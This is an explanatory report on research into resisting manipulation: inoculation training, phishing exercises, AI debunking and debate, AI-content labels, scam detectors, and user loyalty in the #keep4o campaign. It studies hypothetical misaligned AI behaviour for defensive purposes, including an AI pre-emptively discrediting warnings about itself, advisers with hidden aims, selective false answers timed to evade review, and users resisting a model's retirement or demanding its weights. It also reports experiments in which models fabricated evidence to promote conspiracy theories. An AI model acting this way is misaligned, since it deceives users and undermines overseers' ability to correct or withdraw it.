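Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, leaving two to seven days between the training and the attack on their beliefs. The attack lowered belief by 2.22 points among untrained students and by 1.40 among trained ones, so training prevented a little over a third of the drop. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the average in a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains. But on one of the two topics, the benefits of antibiotics, trained students did not differ significantly from untrained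 ones.

Inoculation can also protect a mistaken belief. One of the beliefs in the 1961 experiment was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. A misaligned AI might be able to use the same method to make its users harder to warn about it. It could tell them that experts will call it dangerous, and then refute a weak version of the experts' case.

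### Teaching techniques instead of arguments

Trainers can refute arguments in advance only if they know what the arguments will be. Many researchers now teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead, hoping that the same few techniques appear in many different messages. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes one example, the online game *Bad News*, in which players act as a creator of misinformation and learn six common strategies.

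In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a manipulation technique such as scapegoating or false dichotomies. Participants watched one of these or an unrelated video, then judged ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. In the first five experiments, those who had watched a video on a technique were better at telling which posts used it, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. At the top of that range, the average trained person did better than about 75% of untrained people.

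The effects were smaller on measures closer to behaviour. The videos improved judgements of which posts were trustworthy by 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, and decisions about what to share by 0.10 to 0.22. Some of the smallest effects could have been due to chance.

The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers to identify the technique in a headline. They collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen the videos. Viewers identified the technique more often, but the effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest worth caring about. That amounts to at most four or five extra correct answers per 100 people. Advertisements are cheap and can reach millions, so even this small effect might be worthwhile against mass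 propaganda, though it would hardly protect a particular help desk.

In these tests, people are asked to look for manipulation, but a real manipulator won't prompt them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on emotional language carries over to a feed where people have to notice it unprompted, and found that the effect was limited. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. They showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in the UK on a simulated platform, and inoculation reduced engagement with it more than labelling posts as false did.

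Fransen and colleagues point out that technique training teaches people to recognise a suspicious message but leaves out the part of the original method that strengthens their reasons for what they already believe. People can recognise that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

How long this protection lasts depends on the training and the test. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports full protection against misinformation about climate change after one week. Security courses have a poorer record over longer periods. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people's scores on security quizzes improved straight after a course, but four or five months later were no better than before it. In one of the studies it cites, the gain disappeared after a month.

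### Discernment and distrust

Someone who rejects more false messages after training may have become better at spotting them, or may just be rejecting more of everything. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 false and 100 true messages before and after a course:

| | False messages rejected | True messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both, before the course | 50 | 20 |
| Anna, after the course | 80 | 10 |
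| Ben, after the course | 80 | 50 |

Anna and Ben would get the same score on a test that used only false messages, but Ben now also rejects half of the true ones. In an inbox of 1,000 messages, ten of them false, both would catch about eight of the false ones. Anna would wrongly reject about 99 true messages, while Ben would reject about 495, so many that an employer would soon have to tell him to ignore his training.

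Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the two changes. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* distinguishes the ability to tell real news from fake from a general tendency to call news real or fake. The theory assumes that every message arouses some suspicion, that false ones arouse more on average, and that a person rejects whatever passes his threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of message, the distance between the curves measures discernment:

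d′ = z(share of false messages rejected) − z(share of true messages rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations. Before the course, both trainees have a d′ of 0.84. Anna's rises to 2.12. Ben's is still 0.84, so he has only lowered his threshold.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed earlier experiments in this way and concluded that the games had produced trainees more like Ben. Higham has also criticised a simpler measure that many researchers use, the difference between the average ratings of the two kinds of message. If someone who rejects 16% of false messages and 2% of true ones becomes more suspicious of everything, and then rejects 69% and 31%, the difference grows from 14 points to 38 although d′ stays at about 1. Roozenbeek and colleagues used a difference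 of this kind for their videos, so the objection also applies to their results.

Inoculation researchers have since replied using the critics' own method. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* quotes its conclusion that this happens "without inducing response bias", and notes that the earlier reanalysis covered only eight studies. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues) acknowledged the critics' concern and found that adding feedback exercises to the games improved discernment.

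The larger analysis is the better evidence, and it suggests that general distrust is an avoidable side effect. But two of its five authors, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, also helped make the videos, and *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* still describes researchers as divided. The tests also contain much more manipulation than ordinary life. About half of the posts in the video experiments were manipulative, while a help-desk worker may take hundreds of honest calls for each dishonest one. At that ratio, even a small increase in how often she wrongly refuses calls would matter more to her employer than it does in the experiments.

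### Fake phishing emails at work

Phishing exercises avoid an artificial setting because employees don't know which emails are tests. Usually an employee who clicks on a fake link immediately sees a page that explains the mistake. Security companies sell this "embedded training" widely.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested phishing training for 15 months at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Half of them saw a training page whenever they made a dangerous mistake, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached file. This half made more dangerous mistakes than the untrained half, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

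Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey. Employees could close the page without reading it, and the trial did not test compulsory training.

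Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a large medical provider in California, over eight months. Employees have to take a security course every year, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click on a fake link than those who had taken it long ago. For the embedded training, the researchers compared four versions with a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the control group's.

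One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than people who received one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, although people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such benefit.

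The small gain may also come from the reminder rather than the lesson. In a later trial by Lain's group, described by Ho and colleagues, trained employees did no better than employees who had only been warned by email about the consequences of failing again. A reminder that arrives with the suspicious message seems to work much better. In the 15-month trial, two-thirds of the staff saw a warning above each fake email, and they made dangerous mistakes on about 2.4% of the emails, compared with 7.6% for staff who saw none. The difference probably overstates the benefit, because the company put these warnings only on its fake emails and some employees may have learned that a warning meant the email was fake.

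### How much depends on the lure

At UCSD Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about changes to the vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June could report a 94% drop in failures even if nobody had learned anything. The only way to tell whether training worked is to send the same message at the same time to trained and untrained people. Earlier studies that reported falling failure rates often had no untrained group.

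The choice of lure also affects how useful training looks. The table compares the control group with the average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training would appear to prevent two-thirds of failures in an exercise that used the login email, but almost none in one that used the vacation email. A capable AI would presumably test different lures and keep the ones that worked, so the bottom rows are a better guide to what it could do.

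Avoiding one phishing email is also weak evidence that someone will avoid the next. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails. Embedded training is given only after someone clicks, so these people received none of it before they failed.

### Employees as an alarm

The employees were good at detecting phishing, even though some of them fell for it. Lain and colleagues had the company add a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Staff in the trial reported about 9% of the fake emails they received. They didn't tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who received confirmation after a correct report then reported more.

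The reports also came quickly, with about 10% arriving within five minutes of the email's delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, very probably including one within five minutes. In the last five months, staff reports identified 252 real campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

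About two-thirds of the reports were correct. The number of reports might have overwhelmed the security team, but software sorted them first and left people only about 1.5 emails a day to examine. An overly suspicious worker like Ben therefore does the company very little harm if he reports a genuine message instead of rejecting it, because someone else can check it.

Among employees who had made a dangerous mistake with the email and seen no training page, 6% still reported it straight away. Their reports could protect colleagues or let the company change a stolen password in time.

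However, the trial supports the worry that the people most likely to fall for manipulation may be the least likely to report it. Staff who mainly used one specialised program, such as the sales software in a shop, made the most dangerous mistakes and reported only 7.6% of the fake emails, compared with 22% for office workers who used computers for many purposes.

### Opponents that answer back

None of these trials tested training against an opponent that adapts during a conversation, because the phishing emails, videos and printed essays they used can't reply to a person's doubts. McGuire warned in 1961 that it would be risky to apply his results to attacks by friends or by an authority figure who is physically present. The company in the 15-month trial tried a fake request from its chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff too much.

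His results give reason to expect training to work less well in conversation. Refutations alone gave no protection when the attack immediately switched to new arguments, and an AI can switch as soon as one argument fails. It may also not need an argument at all if a friendly question or a plausible excuse is enough.

AI literacy courses, which teach how chatbots work and where they go wrong, could help people who assume that a fluent answer must be correct. They seem less likely to help against deliberate persuasion, since knowing the AI's aim did not protect participants in the election experiments.

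Role-play seems more promising. A help-desk worker could spend an hour refusing password resets to an AI that plays an angry executive, then a sobbing new employee, then a colleague from IT. She would practise the awkward task of repeatedly saying no to someone who has an answer for everything. Coaching that included practice against the AI did little for the elite debaters, but they were learning to persuade. Refusing may be much easier, because the worker doesn't have to win the argument.

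An employer could test this by randomly assigning workers to role-play, a literacy course or neither, and having an AI phone them a month later without warning. Some of the calls should come from real colleagues with honest requests, to show whether trained workers can spot manipulation or just distrust everyone. If 10% of untrained workers give in to the AI, the trial would need about 435 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a course halves that rate. If only 1% give in, it would need about 4,700 per group, which is more than most help desks employ, so companies would have to pool their results.

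### What training does to yielding and reporting

The UCSD Health results give a rough estimate of how much training lowers p, the chance that one person yields. Averaged over the ten lures, about 13.8% of untrained employees and 12.0% of trained ones clicked. If an attacker contacts 20 people who respond independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 95% to 92%.

Suppose that q, the chance that someone who refuses also reports the attempt, is 10%, close to the rate in the 15-month trial. In the earlier model of an attacker who approaches people one at a time, training would then reduce the attacker's chance of success from 62% to 58%. Doubling q to 20% without training would reduce it to 44%. These figures exaggerate the danger because they count every click as a success, and some people who click never enter a password. They also combine data from two different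 organisations. But p would have to fall by about half to have the same effect as doubling q, and no training in the UCSD Health trial came close to achieving that on average.

An employer might not be able to double q either. Confirming correct reports helped, and a reporting button that takes a second to press presumably did too, but phone calls and chats have no such button unless someone builds one. Phishing exercises could at least measure q if employers counted reports as carefully as they count clicks.

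If an AI contacted every employee at once, even reports made within five minutes could come too late. The company would then depend on safeguards it had set up in advance, such as a sign-in method that doesn't work on a fake website, so that a deceived employee has nothing to type in that the attacker could use.

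## Experiments with AI as adviser, fact-checker and warning system

An AI adviser can be available when an employee encounters a suspicious claim, so she doesn't have to rely on remembering her training. Researchers have tested such advisers mainly by having an AI argue with people who hold a false belief. They have also made the adviser work against its user, to see what happens when people rely on an AI they shouldn't trust.

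### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had used evidence that was too general. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence has little effect on people who hold these beliefs because they want to believe them. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with the model for about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory and responded to the participant's own evidence, while the control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

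Belief fell by 16.8 points more after the conversation than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

The researchers questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. But GPT-4o's effect on British political attitudes had more than halved within a month. One guess is that the results differ because people hear new arguments about politics every week, while someone who has learned why the shadows in a moon-landing photograph look odd may never come across a better reason to doubt the landing. Nobody has tested the two kinds of belief side by side.

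Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, argues that the needs that drew people to the theory remain. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data on 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, which still show a fall in belief of about 20% lasting two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that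 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures above come from the original version, but the main finding seems to hold.

To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of them at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
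|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have small effects that it missed. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own evidence lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic.

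An aligned AI could therefore correct people without first making them fond of it, and one well-aimed message might have most of the effect. But it needs facts, which are scarce just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case. Its participants were 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The chatbot weakened people's beliefs even though it admitted when there was too little information to draw a conclusion. One conversation also seemed to make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. If that result holds up, correcting one false belief could help protect people against later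 ones.

### The same method in reverse

A dishonest AI can also answer someone's doubts one by one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair because their belief could rise or fall.

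The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had about the same effect. Very large changes were more often toward disbelief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

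People did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the one that debunked it, no more biased, and better argued. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more with the promoting AI. The researchers suggest that this AI may have seemed friendlier because it was agreeing with participants, who had picked theories they already found partly credible.

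In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it made little attempt to do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's.

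Truth therefore had little advantage on average until an instruction forced the AI to be accurate. Listeners didn't enforce accuracy themselves because they couldn't check a dozen claims during a conversation. The instruction is a simple version of the stricter rules of argument that Shulman proposed, and it handicapped the dishonest side much more than the honest one. The remaining deception consisted mostly of true statements used misleadingly. For example, an AI could correctly say that governments have released chemicals from aircraft to try to make rain, without mentioning that the white trails behind airliners are condensed water.

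Such a rule protects people only from an AI that follows it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Change in belief, in points | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

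GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, so a developer can build a model that resists such instructions. The other three models readily made false claims to promote the theories. Of these three, Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two, although the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs. This fits the earlier finding that additional false claims add little persuasion.

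Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, from people who knew exactly which lies the AI had told. Someone misled by a private chatbot would get no correction until somebody noticed the deception.

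Misled participants were also reluctant to spread their new belief. Before and after the conversation, the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by about 9 points at most after they heard the case in favour. This is reassuring if the danger is a rumour that depends on people sharing it, but not if an AI is trying to recruit one person, whose silence would help it.

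People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less. These are only correlations, but they support the worry that trust earned by a good adviser will also help a bad one. They also suggest that using AI often is different from trusting it, and that experience may protect people a little.

A debunking AI can also raise a false alarm by arguing against something true. We can learn little about this from these experiments because automated fact-checking classed only 2% of the theories in them as true. The problem could be serious at work. An accountant who suspects that her managers are hiding losses has a conspiracy theory in the literal sense, and a company chatbot that talked her out of it would be helping the managers.

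### Advisers with hidden aims

The AI in the conspiracy experiments argued openly for one side, whereas an adviser with a hidden aim appears to be helping with the user's own decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed decisions, including financial ones, with an AI agent and rated the options before and after. Some agents secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and the people who used those agents shifted their ratings significantly towards it and away from the beneficial ones.

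The researchers also gave some of these agents a set of established psychological tactics, but they did no more damage than the agents with only a hidden aim. This fits Google DeepMind's results with manipulative cues. A harmful adviser may only need to recommend the wrong savings account in a reasonable tone. Sabour and colleagues suspect that people trust AI too much on subjects such as finance because they expect it to be objective.

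Asking such an adviser for reasons may not expose it. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, studied AI systems that help people judge news headlines. A deceptive system can simply call a false headline true, or it can add an explanation that makes the headline seem logical. Deceptive systems that gave explanations could increase belief in false news and were more convincing than honest ones. An explanation adds little transparency if the reader can't check it. This is also a difficulty for Christiano's message filter, which relies on such explanations.

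A misleading chatbot can also change what people remember. In an experiment reported by NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, 180 people read an article about an election, drug development or shoplifting. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that inserted false details, and others read an AI summary that also contained false details. Those who talked with the misleading chatbot later had the most false memories of the article and the fewest correct ones, and they were less sure of their correct answers. The misleading summary had a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

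People often catch a lie by comparing it with what they remember, so they are harder to protect when they lose confidence in correct memories. A clerk who correctly remembers agreeing to a £5,000 limit might accept £50,000 if her AI assistant has just gone over the contract with her and got the figure wrong.

### Two AIs in front of a human judge

A person who can't check an adviser's claims might have a second AI challenge those claims. Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018, called AI safety via debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that an honest debater can point out a flaw the judge wouldn't have found alone.

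Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debates without hidden information, and these did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and adds experiments with 507 people.

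The judges had to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Some judges answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements.

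| What the judges used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy significantly, while a single adviser did not. But judges in the debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random guessing would have raised their score. They finished only about nine points ahead of the people with a single adviser, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

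An earlier experiment makes the result more believable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm opinions. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

These comparisons put the single adviser at a disadvantage. In Carro and colleagues' design, it defended the wrong statement in half of the sessions, whereas a real adviser may be right nearly all the time. Someone who blindly followed an adviser that was right 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time, far more often than the judges who read debates. Debate is valuable because it helps protect against an adviser that lies when it matters, but it also exposes the user to a well-argued case for the wrong answer every time, even when the first adviser was honest.

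A second AI adviser seems most useful when it has relevant information the user lacks and can point to evidence she can check. If two AIs disagree about what a 200-page contract allows, one of them can quote the clause. If they disagree about whether a caller is really the finance director, they may have no more information than the clerk who took the call, in which case their arguments would only waste her time.

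Accuracy also depends on how several human judges combine their opinions. Voting after a debate gave the best results, but group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after reading were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An organisation could act on the confident answers and investigate the others, although only about 28% of answers reached that level of confidence.

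Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models would be cheaper but less reliable. Reading the debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained with an AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. A persuasive misaligned AI might exploit human judges' weaknesses too.

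### Labels on AI messages

A much simpler warning is a label saying that an AI wrote the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author, 94.6% believed it. But the labels had no significant effect on how far participants changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

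Other studies have found that labels matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another experiment, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. Labels may therefore affect people's opinion of a message more than how much it changes their views, though the legal experiment suggests they can also change what people intend to do.

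In that experiment, the label removed an advantage that the AI's advice had earned on its merits. An honest AI adviser may lose its advantage in the same way. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots weaken these beliefs despite being recognised as AI, not because of it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in an experiment with 955 people that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human. The content seems to matter more than who people think wrote it, so a label can't be expected to stop a persuasive lie.

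A misaligned AI also has no reason to label its own messages. If honest systems always label theirs, people may start to assume that anything without a label comes from a human. A label would help most when knowing that the speaker is an AI is enough to expose the lie, as when a voice on the phone claims to be someone's daughter.

### Scam warnings and false alarms

A scam detector gives a more specific warning than a label because it flags the messages that look dangerous. Phone companies, banks and chat services can run one on calls, payments or messages. Email warnings helped staff in Lain and colleagues' phishing trial, but they appeared only on fake emails, so there were no false alarms, whereas a detector for phone calls would raise many.

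If one call in 500 is a scam, and a detector flags 80% of scams and 1% of honest calls, a customer will get about six false warnings for every correct one. Some of the false warnings will interrupt calls from her doctor or her bank's real fraud team, and after a few months she may dismiss all warnings without reading them.

The calls that the detector doesn't flag can be more dangerous. Let m be the share of scams that it misses, a the chance that the customer falls for a scam despite a warning, and b the chance that she falls for one without a warning. Her overall chance of falling for a scam is then

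(1 − m) × a + m × b.

Suppose a woman used to fall for 10% of scam calls, and now falls for 5% of those that a scam detector warns her about. If the detector misses 20% of scams and she stays as careful as before when it is silent, her overall risk drops from 10% to 6%. But she may come to treat silence as proof that a call is safe. If that makes her fall for 30% of the scams it misses, her overall risk is 10% again, the same as without the detector.

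If an attacker can test its script against the detector and finds wording that gets past it half the time, her risk rises to 17.5%, and she would be safer without the detector. These figures are invented, but they show why a bank needs to judge its warnings by comparing the total losses of similar customers with and without them, rather than by counting the scams flagged. It also needs to repeat the comparison as attackers adapt.

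### Relying on an adviser that is usually right

The customer's mistake is a form of over-reliance, though it can be sensible from her point of view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging questions with the help of an AI they knew was usually, but not always, correct. It tried different ways of supporting them and concluded that it was hard to help them meaningfully.

A small calculation shows one reason for this. Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a supervisor working alone answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions out of 100. The adviser will be right on 27 of those and the supervisor on seven. If she can't tell which seven, she does best by accepting the adviser's answer every time, but then she catches none of its mistakes.

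An employee who reviews an AI adviser's answers can still be useful if she writes down her own answer before seeing the adviser's. When the two agree, they are wrong less than 5% of the time, so the employer can focus its checks on the disagreements. This method takes more work than simply approving the adviser's answers, and it fails if the adviser can choose when to be wrong. A misaligned adviser would give false answers only to questions on which it expects her to make the same mistake.

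An employer can test for over-reliance on AI much as it tests whether staff fall for phishing. It could put 20 recommendations it knows to be wrong among several hundred genuine ones and count how many the supervisor rejects. If she approves 18 of them, her review gives the company very little protection. As with training, the test should also count the correct recommendations she rejects.

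## Observed loyalty to chatbots and work done for AI agents

Most people in these experiments talked with an AI for a few minutes and never used it again. The best evidence about loyalty comes instead from chatbots people already use every day. The clearest case began in August 2025, when OpenAI took away a model that some of its users loved.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, which gave many people time to get used to it. It was warm and agreeable, at times too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter users.

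On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and protests (Lai 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*).

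Those subscribers didn't always get the model they had chosen. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone who paid to keep GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when she was upset.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth people had missed. The announcement set off a second protest. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". According to the Chinese version, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿* (2026), the campaign demanded restored access, a signed apology and the public release of the model's weights.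 This time OpenAI didn't give in, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the announced date.

### What the protesters wanted and what they got

Not everyone who protested was attached to GPT-4o. Lai's study covers 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment, for instance by mourning a named companion, about 13% described depending on the model for work, and 6% did both. Many other posts were too short or vague to fit any of the study's categories.

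Some people mainly objected to having no choice, which can make a person angry about losing a tool even if they feel no loyalty to it. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The sample is small, but customers have made similar complaints about other software updates that companies imposed on them.

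The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so they can't show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users, though they do show that a small group can be persistent. Wu later collected 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag, dated August 2025 to March 2026. The attachment wasn't limited to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over a model that had felt like a friend.

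The campaign delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI says that feedback from these users also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But giving the model back to paying customers probably cost OpenAI little, and the company refused to do so again once few people were using it.

A six-month delay could matter a great deal if a company were withdrawing a model because it had found signs of misalignment. The company would have a stronger reason to stand firm than OpenAI had in August 2025. It would also have to convince people who liked the model, some of whom might see the evidence as an excuse.

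Granting the demand for the weights would have been more dangerous. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it controlled the only copies. If it had published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could have run the model, and nobody could have recalled it later. The campaigners wanted to keep a companion or a useful tool, but releasing the weights would also help a misaligned model that was trying to avoid being switched off.

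A model can benefit from loyal users without planning to, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, but its announcement offered "special context" only for GPT-4o. If companies hesitate to retire models that users love, those models will last longer, whether or not they are the safest.

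### How many people are attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. The company looks for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

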